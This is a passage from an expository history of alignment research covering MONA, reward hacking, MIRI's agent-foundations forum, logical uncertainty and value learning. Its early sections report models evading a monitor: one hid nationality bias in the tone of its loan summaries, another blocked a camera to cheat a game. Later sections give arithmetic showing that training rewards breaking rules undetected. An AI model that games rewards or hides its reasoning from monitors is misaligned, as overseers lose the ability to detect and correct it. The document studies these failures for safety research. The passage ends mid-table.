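Next, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers made up the data so that the correct answer was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones. Deciding by whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the correct answer only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

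Over five runs, MONA reached roughly this limit. The ordinary method exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone and to use that tone when making its decision. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary method's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

The monitor was not the reason for the secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect that earlier training had already made the model less likely to mention it.

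#### Blocking a camera

The third experiment was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. An honest solution that takes 10 moves earns 0.90, while blocking the camera and using both boxes in 25 moves earns 1.75.

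Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. Agents that the researchers had started off with the cheating strategy also stopped using it when trained with MONA. This suggests that MONA changes the agents' incentives rather than just keeping them from discovering the cheat.

#### What the overseer may look at

The protection disappears if approval depends on what happens after the agent acts. In one loan experiment, the researchers rated each summary by whether a second, unchanging copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again. At the extreme, an overseer who lets every plan play out in the real world and rewards the result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

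So an overseer has to judge whether a plan seems good, which is close to what Christiano had in mind. But no human overseer in these experiments reflected for hours, as Hugh does in his proposal. A language model did the grading in the first two, and in the game the researchers calculated approval from a strategy they already knew to be right. The results are good evidence that rating single steps removes the incentive for multi-step cheating. They are much weaker evidence on whether people can judge an agent more capable than themselves.

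MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognizes the expected tests and prints the answers. And it keeps agents from learning excellent strategies that people don't understand. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using the method on the AI of early 2025, when people could still detect and correct most cheating.

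One reader doubted that developers would ever accept this loss in performance. MONA is most valuable when nobody can see the harm that long-term optimization is doing, and in those cases developers see only the loss.

### Follow-up work in 2026

The only direct follow-up is a small study by Nathan Heath, an independent researcher. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the camera game and replaces the perfect overseer with one that has to learn what to approve of. Heath trained one classifier to recognize intended behaviour and another to recognize cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval score. The first two rows of the table come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

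| Training method | Cheated | Did what the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat.

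Meanwhile, cheating in ordinary systems had become harder to dismiss. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, traces its progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks that AI agents carried out on their own. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, but their methods have become more sophisticated. Farquhar and colleagues judged in January 2025 that current systems did not need MONA, which was reasonable then but is much less so now.

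In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) attributes such attacks to training incentives. An agent gets a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, suppose success adds 10 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 15. An agent that obeys the rule succeeds 40 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 4. One that breaks it succeeds 90 percent of the time and gets caught 20 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 9 − 3 = 6, so training favours breaking the rule. If further training teaches the agent to evade the monitor and it gets caught only 5 percent of the time, the expected reward rises to 8.25.

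The same calculation applies to an approval-directed agent that learns from ratings, with Hugh as the monitor. MONA removes the reward for preparing a deception several steps ahead, but the agent can still gain from a single misleading proposal.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tried to avoid teaching models to fool their judges. When a monitor detects cheating, their method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, rather than lowering the score. The researchers delete these parameters after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed, while the models still learned the intended task. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

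## The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, 2014–2016

Christiano's December 2014 notice about approval-directed agents appeared on a site that MIRI had just opened. In *Welcome!*, Fallenstein (2014) thanked Slepnev, whose request had brought the 2012 essay to LessWrong, for "the initial impetus" and Elliott Jin for helping to build the site, which did not yet have a name.

### From an email list to a public site

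According to LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory. Others had written about similar topics on LessWrong. Anyone could read the new forum, and so follow discussions that had previously gone on by email, but at first only people with an invitation could post or comment.

Fallenstein explained that Friendly AI research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong. MIRI also had a backlog of results that were easy enough to write up but hard to explain to strangers, and it could share them sooner with readers who knew the background. A comment under *New forum for MIRI research*, the LessWrong announcement, gives another reason for a separate forum, which is that academics sent to LessWrong wondered why the decision theory posts were on the same site as discussions of polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

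In March 2015 MIRI opened the forum to outside contributions and named it the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. A non-member could log in with a Facebook account and submit a link to work published elsewhere, such as a post on a personal blog. At first only members could see the link. After one member clicked "Like", members could reply, and a second Like made the link public. Comments by non-members also needed two Likes. The administrators promised full posting rights to people who had submitted good work of their own.

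Getting two Likes was much easier than passing a journal's peer review, and an author could do it within minutes. But a newcomer still had to interest two people whom MIRI had already admitted, whereas a post on LessWrong was initially visible to everyone, even if it proved unpopular.

The system annoyed some of the people it was meant to attract. One reader's link appeared after getting two Likes, but their replies underneath stayed hidden, so visitors saw only half of the conversation. Someone in Oxford pointed out that many productive people there had no Facebook account, including "Nick and Anders", presumably Bostrom and Sandberg. The organisers agreed that they should add another way to log in, but they were short of programmer time.

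### Who wrote for the forum

MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reports 139 posts by its researchers and collaborators in 2015, or between two and three a week. Splitting the posts by affiliation is harder because the forum's posts later moved into an archive that mixes them with LessWrong's, and some have the wrong date. Slepnev's first post is now dated August 2017, although MIRI linked to it in March 2015.

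Two small samples give a rough idea of the forum's posts. The first is the eight posts that MIRI recommended when it opened the forum to the public. The second is seven posts dated between 10 and 23 December 2015 on GreaterWrong (2015), an alternative site for reading LessWrong. These seven include technical posts by known forum contributors and two links from an account called "IAFF-User-111", after the forum's initials. The December sample may have missed a post by someone less well known.

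| Sample | MIRI research staff | Paid MIRI associates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight posts recommended in March 2015 | 4 (Fallenstein 3, Soares 1) | – | 4 (Benson-Tilsen, Christiano, LaVictoire, Slepnev) |
| Seven posts from December 2015 | 2 (Garrabrant, Taylor) | 3 (Benson-Tilsen, Demski, Kosoy) | 2 (both by the numbered account) |

LaVictoire joined MIRI's staff in March 2015, the month the forum launched. People outside the staff wrote at least half of the posts in each sample, but by December MIRI was paying most of those writers.

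The December posts have 32 comments in total. Fifteen are under one post by Jessica Taylor, and two posts have none. An early user had warned that responses would be sparse because mathematical proposals take a long time to write, read and digest, and had asked people not to be discouraged if nobody seemed to be responding.

### Decisions based on proofs

Slepnev's post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* is about agents that make decisions by proving theorems. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) needs something like a cause in mathematics, because its choice also matters wherever somebody has worked out what its program will do. The ordinary notion of a cause doesn't fit mathematics, since it makes no sense to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4.

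Suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Let A be the statement "the agent presses" and o the statement "the agent wins". Write □ for "the usual axioms of arithmetic prove that". Slepnev's rule is

A ↔ □(A → o)

The agent presses exactly when it can prove that pressing means winning. A appears on both sides, but a theorem of logic guarantees that such a statement exists, provided that A occurs only inside the □ on the right. The rule then settles what the agent does in each situation:

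| The agent wins | What it has to prove before it presses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever it does | "If I press, I win", which is trivial here | Presses and wins |
| Only if it presses | "If I press, I press" | Presses and wins |
| Only if it does not press | "I do not press" | Does not press and wins |
| Never | "I do not press" | Does not press and loses |

In the third row, if the agent could prove that it does not press the button, its rule would make it press, and the axioms would prove that too, contradicting themselves. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent does not press it. The agent wins whenever winning is possible, and the argument does not refer to physical causes.

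Fallenstein found the post "really interesting" because it let people compare UDT and modal agents in the same framework. Modal agents decide whether to cooperate by proving things about each other's code. Fallenstein also posted an implementation of UDT in this style. In its review of 2015, MIRI described its code for modal agents as its most novel work on decision theory that year.

Another problem was how an agent should reason about actions it will not take. In logic, a false statement implies everything. If the agent does not press a button, then "if it presses, it wins" and "if it presses, it loses" are both true, so neither helps it decide. At MIRI's first workshop of 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. Roughly, a spurious implication should need a long proof, because the proof first has to show that the agent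 will not press the button.

Sam Eisenstat showed on the forum that the conjecture was false. Garrabrant revised it, and Eisenstat refuted the new version too. Neither was on MIRI's staff at the time. MIRI eventually rejected the proof-length approaches it had explored, although its researchers still gave them some thought. The 2012 LessWrong arguments about what a simulated person might do were never settled as clearly, because nobody could produce a counterexample.

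### Kosoy's probabilities for mathematical questions

An agent often has to assign probabilities to questions that have a definite answer, because it lacks the time to work the answer out. Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty. Christiano's 2012 definition and Kosoy's 2014 measure of intelligence both relied on such probabilities.

One contributor had used "logical expectations" without defining them, and members in a forum thread encouraged the contributor to specify the models fully so that people could prove theorems about them. The contributor agreed and hoped to write soon about an approach based on complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Kosoy developed such an approach on the forum in 2015 and called it "optimal predictors".

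Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces the idea with a bet. You and a friend see a car with the number 7614829. Your friend guesses that the number is not prime and offers you odds of 10 to 1. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about one in ln N of the numbers around N is prime, which is 0.063 here. This number is odd, which doubles the chance, since half of all numbers are even. It is not divisible by 3 or 5 either, which raises the chance by factors of 3/2 and 5/4:

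0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24

Kosoy rounds sooner and gets 22 percent. At a probability of 24 percent, risking $1 to win $10 if 7614829 is prime has an expected value of 0.24 × $10 − 0.76 × $1 = $1.64, so the bet is worth taking. You would lose it, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

Standard probability theory does not allow the 24 percent estimate. The number itself determines whether it is prime, so the probability can only be 0 or 1. Kosoy avoids this problem by considering a family of questions and asking how well any fast program could do on them.

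Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no, and let k measure the size of the questions. A program P is optimal if, for every rival program Q,

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

E is the average over randomly chosen questions of size k, and ε(k) is an error that quickly becomes negligible as k grows. Both programs must run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. This is the usual standard for a feasible calculation.

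When errors are squared, a fast program that can't tell certain questions apart does best by answering each with the fraction of them whose answer is yes. If that fraction is 24 percent, always answering 0.24 gives an average squared error of 0.24 × 0.76² + 0.76 × 0.24² ≈ 0.18, compared with 0.24 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

The licence plate is an illustration, since computers can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time. The definition is more useful for questions that are hard for computers too. Modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, there are yes-or-no questions about them on which no fast program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Kosoy proved that an estimator that always answers ½ is then optimal for these questions.

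Kosoy's estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under certain conditions, when an optimal estimator gives estimates between 0.2 and 0.3, the correct answer is yes for between 20 and 30 percent of those questions, at least for large k. If two events exclude each other, their estimates add up to the estimate that one or the other happens. To estimate how likely L is given M, one can divide the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M, as long as M is not too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same estimates on average.

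Dividing by the estimate for M works even if M is false, provided no fast program can tell, because the estimate is then above zero. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that one can reason from a falsehood for as long as one lacks the computing power to recognize it as false. This offers a way around the difficulty that defeated Garrabrant's conjecture. An agent that can't yet work out what it will do can ask what would follow from each of its options, without every answer being true. Kosoy applied the method to decision theory in one of the December 2015 posts.

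Kosoy proved that such an estimator exists for every problem if each question size comes with a short extra string of "advice". The result is of limited use for finding one, because the advice is the best short program for that size, and there may be no way to calculate which program that is.

A stronger result covers problems where a program can generate random questions with answers that are right on average. Kosoy's method tries every program up to a maximum length on these examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. With a maximum length of 10 bits, it would run 2,047 programs on 10,000 examples each. The maximum length grows so slowly with k that the number of programs remains manageable, at least in theory.

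For some other families of questions, Kosoy proved that no optimal estimator exists without advice. The exact conditions were still an open problem when MIRI announced the paper in December 2016. MIRI presented it as a different approach from Garrabrant's logical inductors, with more emphasis on efficiency. Kosoy had avoided assigning probabilities to isolated statements such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", because a bet on one might never be settled.

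### The argument over scope

Kosoy's method of choosing the program that does best on examples is a form of machine learning, and its justification in the paper comes from statistical learning theory. General advances in machine learning were nevertheless off topic on the forum. It covered the problems on MIRI's research agenda, including decision theory, logical uncertainty, value learning and how to build an AI that accepts correction. Moderators could close discussions of philosophy of mind, existential risk or human rationality unless the author applied them directly to one of these problems.

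The first version of the rules went further and excluded anything that nobody could yet "usefully" put into mathematics. A LessWrong reader thought this might discourage the rough work that comes before a formal model and encourage people to add pointless formulas. The organisers changed the wording to exclude "non-technical philosophizing" instead.

They kept the restriction on machine learning, which angered another commenter, who called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and refused to take part. This critic did not believe safety research could develop separately from AI research. The critic argued that recommendation programs at companies such as Google and Facebook were probably already showing whisky ads to alcoholics, and that learning to prevent this would help people immediately and teach researchers something about the larger problem. The critic also thought time spent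 on idealized agents like AIXI was probably wasted, because the first general AI might be only 10 to 15 years away and a theory that ignored practical limits would be useless until it was nearly complete.

Taylor, who was working for MIRI while finishing a master's degree in AI, replied that the rule excluded less than it seemed to. A post arguing that deep learning can or can't learn human values would be on topic, as would a small demonstration of value learning like the one the critic wanted. A report on how well deep learning did in standard tests would be off topic.

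Taylor also defended assuming unlimited computing power at first. If nobody can design a safe AI even with an infinitely fast computer, it is hard to say much about designing one for a real machine. Researchers could first find a design that relies on the universal prior, then ask whether practical learning algorithms predict well enough to replace that prior. Methods that work for weak systems might fail for a superintelligence, which could face decisive choices unlike anything in its training data. When the critic complained that AIXI had shown that the pure theory of intelligence was "dead simple" and useless in practice, Taylor answered that a dead simple theory of Friendly AI would be very welcome.

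Taylor also pointed out that Alan Turing had worked out the basics of computer science before suitable computers existed. The critic replied that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer almost a century before Turing, and that theory usually explains devices people already know how to build. In the critic's view, the first superintelligence would be a patchwork of special-purpose techniques, so proofs about a simple ideal agent might have no bearing on it.

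Taylor thought general AI was fairly unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and another participant gave a median estimate close to 2070. As of 2026, the critic's forecast looks far better than either. But the critic was wrong about the patchwork, because the leading neural networks learn a wide range of skills in much the same way. That makes a general theory of learning systems more plausible than the critic allowed, though developers do not use logical inductors or optimal estimators to make these networks safe.

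The restriction may have mattered less than MIRI's own priorities. Value learning was on the forum's list of topics, but MIRI reported that it had been a low priority in 2015 and produced no big advances. Work on AI that accepts correction went more slowly than expected, while work on logical uncertainty went better. Outsiders who wrote about logic, unlike those who wrote about human values, were therefore working on what MIRI's staff cared about most. Forum users still showed some interest in human values, since the December post with fifteen comments was Taylor's sketch of a value-learning AI.

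### From contributor to employee

After a successful fundraiser in the summer of 2015, MIRI began paying its research associates, who were based elsewhere, to spend a significant part of their time on its research. Kosoy, Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Garrabrant all took such positions, so it is hard to call them outsiders after that.

Several contributors then joined MIRI's staff. After LaVictoire, MIRI hired Taylor in August 2015 and Garrabrant in December. Demski had signed on as a research fellow by the time of MIRI's public online Q&A in October 2016. Benson-Tilsen followed in June 2017, according to MIRI's staff page. MIRI later hired Eisenstat, who had been building deep learning models at Google, and listed Eisenstat's earlier work on decision theory and self-reference among its reasons for interest.

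The forum was probably not the main reason for these hires. MIRI said that its 2015 workshops and summer programme led directly to Garrabrant's job offer, and Demski had been attending workshops since 2013. But a public record of posts would have helped MIRI judge people, because forum contributors had already shown two abilities that its staff said they valued. In the 2016 question session, Taylor described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who can take a thorny philosophical problem and break off a part to formalize, and another staff member said that MIRI was giving priority to people who write well and quickly.

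Kosoy was still an associate at the end of 2016. When MIRI announced a later paper by Kosoy, about forecasting environments more complex than the forecaster, it referred readers to the forum for more of this research. Christiano and Slepnev never moved from the forum to MIRI's staff.

The group continued after MIRI's own programme ended. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant as members of a team at Resolution that will continue this line of research.

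### The Alignment Forum

By 2018 the site had become difficult to maintain, and newcomers found it hard to get started. The field had also grown, and researchers who trained neural networks had little reason to post on a forum for agent foundations. The LessWrong team agreed with the forum's organisers to build a replacement using LessWrong's software. The first test version was released on 10 July 2018, and the official launch followed on 29 October (EA Forum, 2020). Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of the main goals was to make it easier for new people to start technical research.

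The new site dropped the old restriction on machine learning. Its organisers asked 34 people they had invited to the test to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. Theoretical research like MIRI's scored 4.4, and machine-learning research like that at OpenAI and DeepMind scored 4.2.

The Alignment Forum also ended the separation from LessWrong. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and members can promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. Outsiders still need a member's approval to appear on the Alignment Forum, much as in 2015, but the public can read their work on LessWrong in the meantime.

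Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement. One complained that it created an explicit ranking on the site, with special symbols and votes for people the moderators had approved. There were between 50 and 100 members at launch, and the organisers expected to add new ones rarely. In August 2021 the organisers made it easier for non-members to submit work, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*

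## Narrow and ambitious value learning, 2015

MIRI gave value learning a low priority in 2015, but Christiano kept writing about it on his own blog. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), he pointed out that people can mean very different things when they say an AI should learn what they want and then help them get it.

Christiano distinguished two things people mean by "value learning". In ambitious value learning, an AI learns a person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. In narrow value learning, an AI learns what someone is trying to do at the moment, such as fixing a software bug without introducing new ones. Dewey's 2011 equation covers both, since it doesn't specify what the candidate utility functions are about.

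### One request under both readings

One of Christiano's examples is a person who wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. Suppose she is an architect meeting a client. A narrow assistant picks three o'clock because eleven would force a colleague to move another meeting. It also corrects the wrong address she gave the client, a mistake she would recognize as soon as someone mentioned it.

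An ambitious assistant considers what the appointment is for. This client's project would keep her at the firm for another four years, and after reading years of her letters, the assistant concludes with 80 percent confidence that she would be happier as a teacher. Suppose it rates those four years at 5, a teaching career she enjoys at 9 and one she regrets at 2. Pushing her towards teaching is then worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than 5, so it lets the appointment fall through and starts looking for teaching posts. It could ask her first, but it would not treat her answer as final, because she may be wrong about what she wants.

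An assistant between these two extremes might know that she is trying to see more of her children this year, and so avoid scheduling evening appointments, without having a view on whether she should be an architect.

Christiano's impression was that researchers worried about AI safety were mostly thinking of ambitious value learning, while those with more practical aims were mostly thinking of the narrow kind. He thought most of the practical group didn't see ambitious value learning as a goal, even in the long term.

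### Telling preferences from mistakes

Ambitious value learning requires answers that people don't have. People contradict themselves about simple matters, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano doubted that there is always a single thing a person "wants". The AI would also have to extend people's preferences to questions they have never faced, including which kinds of creatures matter and what to do with technologies that don't exist yet.

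*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) discusses AI that watches a user, infers what the user wants and then helps. Christiano set most of the practical obstacles aside to see what remained. Machine-learning researchers already had a method for the inference step, inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Christiano found this direction particularly promising because people could start building such systems at once and would see fairly clearly if their ability to control AI was falling behind their ability to build it.

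In the "easy" version of the problem, the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It only has to find some reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this version was far from solved, and that it would still be very hard if the person were making simple decisions in a toy world.

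The table predicts the person perfectly, so an AI that follows it will play chess as badly as the person does. To play better on the person's behalf, the AI has to know which moves were mistakes. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the most accurate model of a person reproduces every mistake. The AI can do better only if it has a separate account of how people make mistakes, which is why Christiano called that account "the main affair".

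Existing models of human error were crude. A common one assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value to them. Someone choosing between actions worth 2 and 0 would pick the better one about 88 percent of the time. This works for random slips, but if a bad habit makes someone pick the worse action 88 percent of the time, the model implies that they prefer it.

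In a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, people behave sensibly enough that a crude model of their behavior is adequate. Christiano doubted that such a model would be adequate for designing a city or running a company, and he did not expect science to supply a better one automatically. Cognitive scientists might find that the question of what the brain optimizes is badly posed. The most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which no one wants an AI to pursue for them.

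He focused on this problem because he expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour anyway. Language models have largely met that expectation, but their success at prediction has not revealed which human choices are mistakes.

### Five explanations of the same shopping

It is hard to determine what a person values from their behaviour alone. In one invented example, a woman always buys cake when a bakery puts its cakes by the till, but always buys fruit when the cakes are at the back of the shop.

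| How she chooses | What she prefers | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Cake when it is by the till, fruit otherwise | Nothing, as she already gets what she wants |
| She can't resist food in front of her | Fruit | Moving the cakes to the back |
| She won't walk to the back | Cake | Moving the cakes to the till |
| She always picks what she likes less | Fruit when the cakes are by the till, cake otherwise | Swapping whatever she buys |
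| By a fixed routine that ignores her preferences | Nothing in particular | Nothing |

All five explanations predict the same purchases, but the second and third imply opposite changes to the shop. Asking her is of limited help because her answer is also behavior, which Christiano's table already contains, and someone still has to assume that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly.

### The theorem of 2018

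Mindermann and Armstrong gave the problem a mathematical form. In their notation, a reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to every action in every situation. A planner p is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of a person's good sense, biases and bad habits. If π is the person's complete behaviour, the AI learns only that

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because a planner can always produce π whatever reward function it receives. So observation alone can't rule out any reward function. They also applied an earlier result to show that whatever an AI in this position does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

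Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the silly ones are simple too. Three of the explanations in the table (the perfect chooser, the perverse one and the fixed routine) follow mechanically from the woman's behaviour. The perfect chooser uses Dewey's trick of rewarding an agent for doing exactly what it does. An explanation that reproduces π can't be much shorter than π, and these three are hardly any longer than π.

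To take made-up lengths, if π takes a million bits to describe, a recipe like this might add 100. The correct explanation might add 50,000, because it has to include how strongly each bias acts on her. Under the universal prior's weighting, the silly explanation would then be 2^49,900 times as probable as the correct one.

Nor can simplicity tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Take the correct pair p and R, reverse every reward, and replace the planner with one that reverses them back before using them:

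(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two reversals cost only a few bits, and an AI that settled on this pair would work against everything the person cares about.

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that, given a reasonable programming language, the silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. They argued but could not prove that the correct explanation is longer, partly because it has to capture the details of very specific human biases. For instance, an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and change their own verdicts when the order of the questions changes.

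In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong test some obvious repairs. They found that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three simple cases, but using one silly explanation in some situations and another in the rest gets around the rule. The same ambiguity affects manipulation. If an advert changes what the woman buys, her behaviour fits both the theory that she now likes the product and the theory that the advert overrode what she likes.

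People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses every day, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong inferred that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they called normative assumptions. An AI would need such assumptions too. Their paper thanks Christiano, among many others, but doesn't cite his essay.

Rohin Shah edited a series of posts on value learning on the Alignment Forum in 2018 and 2019, and a reader there proposed learning people's values in two stages. The AI would first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, perhaps somewhere safe with time to think and good company. Then it would learn their values only from lives like that. Shah replied that this assumes people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. The reader thought people were almost certainly wrong about that too, but Shah still considered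 it a better assumption than most, since an approximate answer might be enough for a very good future.

### Christiano's case for narrow learning

If ambitious learning is this hard, it matters how much narrow learning can do. Christiano acknowledged that a very capable machine could make plans no human would think of, and that people will eventually want to use that ability for more than catching wrong addresses. He still thought other safety researchers had dismissed narrow learning too quickly.

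One reason is that some of the goals people have now are very general. The architect wants to stay in control of her AI systems, acquire resources and better understand what she wants. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals, so it wouldn't have to lose out to less scrupulous AIs, and whatever it gained would remain hers to use. It would need a robust understanding of "control" but not a theory of population ethics, and it could keep asking her questions as circumstances changed.

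Narrow learning might also improve how people work out their long-term values. Suppose the architect is deciding whether to move to another city and forgets the school fees she listed an hour ago. An assistant can remind her without knowing how much she cares about schools or cities. Christiano suggested that deliberation with such errors removed could define what is valuable, much as in his 2012 essay. And if people can form sophisticated plans by working with AI assistants, as in his bootstrapping proposals, they might only need help with their short-term goals.

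He claimed only that good narrow learning would make the control problem much simpler, even for superintelligent systems, and admitted that nobody understood the relationship very well.

A reader of Shah's series objected to the part about deliberation, arguing that people may think safely only because they can't do everything they want while they are thinking. Someone might wish to make themselves permanently certain that God exists before considering any further questions. They can't, and after more thought they may be glad of it. An assistant that granted the wish would end the deliberation it was supposed to improve. Christiano's argument has a gap here, since it presumes that errors in deliberation go against the person's own short-term aims, and in this case the error is what the person wants.

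### When the means lose their purpose

The same reader asked how a narrow learner would notice that a goal had become outdated. People value dollars because they can buy things with them. If the currency collapsed, an AI that had learned only that its owner likes dollars might sell the owner's house for what had been a good price a week earlier.

Shah conceded that by default the AI wouldn't notice a change in its owner's priorities, and he knew of no research on the question. He expected priorities to shift gradually, which would give the AI time to ask before errors built up. When unsure, it could keep its owner's options open. A reader doubted that a narrow learner could tell which options are worth keeping. Someone who knows the ultimate goal can work that out easily, but an AI that doesn't know it has to learn each case separately, like a child who memorizes a multiplication table without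 understanding multiplication.

Another difficulty is that an AI may come to treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved how badly this can turn out in a world with only three states:

- The agent usually waits in a common state, which is worth 0. At each step it can try to leave, and it succeeds with a small probability ε.
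- It then reaches a preparatory state, which is worth −1. It can stay there or move on.
- Moving on takes it to the goal, which is worth a large amount M, and from there it returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average, the best possible result. If someone mistakenly gives the preparatory state a reward of 5 because it leads to something good, the agent's measured reward is about 1.03 per step for moving on and 5 for staying in the preparatory state. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

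Marklund and colleagues proved that in this world even a slight confusion of means and ends has the same result, provided that M is large enough and ε small enough. They also showed that the confusion can come from a standard method of learning rewards, which asks people to choose between short clips of behaviour. If people prefer clips that lead somewhere good, the method treats getting close to the goal as rewarding in itself. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder to fetch a key in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it stayed on the top rung.

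Their more practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats people who wash their hands compulsively. It has learned from transcripts that getting a patient to wait a minute before washing is good. A cured patient stops coming, and the AI then gets no more reward, so it keeps asking for one minute and never works up to an hour. Marklund and colleagues accept that the company would notice and fix this, but the AI might then get stuck on some other intermediate step.

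The proof covers only the three-state world. Christiano's narrow learner would keep taking feedback, and the architect would soon notice that her assistant kept preparing for meetings without holding any. The objection is stronger when people can't tell for years whether a means still serves its purpose.

A learner could avoid both difficulties if it knew why people want things. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* offers a formula for this:

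V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value a person puts on an outcome o, and r(o) is the value they put on the outcome in itself. Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of each further outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam rates catching flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 percent. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even if it has no value to her in itself. If she learns that she is already immune, its value drops to 0. Dollars would likewise drop in value if shops stopped accepting them.

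The method also extends to things a person has never had a chance to react to. For example, one can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens the stranger's health.

This brings back part of the ambitious problem, since the AI now has to know what the means are for. Shah accepted something like this in the discussion, where he expected a narrow learner to pick up a rough idea of people's ultimate values, such as that they don't want to die, without being able to turn it into a function to maximize. A good human assistant is in a similar position. Mistakes also remain a problem. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they believe it is harmless.

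### What happened to the terms

Shah's series reprinted both of Christiano's essays and changed the vocabulary. When a reader asked how Christiano's goal inference essay related to ambitious value learning, Shah answered that the easy goal inference problem is ambitious value learning with unlimited computing power and data.

Shah used "ambitious learning" to mean inferring an explicit utility function that an AI could safely maximize, and "narrow learning" to mean producing the behaviour people want within some domain, without expecting it to carry over to unfamiliar situations. On this definition, an AI that learns which food somebody likes is very narrow, one that helps with their life goals is much less so, and one that behaves well in every situation is hardly distinguishable from a successful ambitious learner.

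A reader noticed that imitation and approval-directed agents now counted as narrow value learning, although Christiano's definition seemed to leave them out. Shah had changed the meaning on purpose, thinking both definitions described the same thing. A system has to learn someone's immediate goals to imitate them well or predict their approval.

Later in the series, Shah argued that an AI that has only learned narrowly needs continual feedback to act for a very long time, such as centuries. Another reader replied that this confused how much of a person's values an AI learns with whether it keeps receiving feedback, and suggested a grid of four cases. The examples here are illustrations.

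| | Learns all of a person's values | Learns some of them |
|---|---|---|
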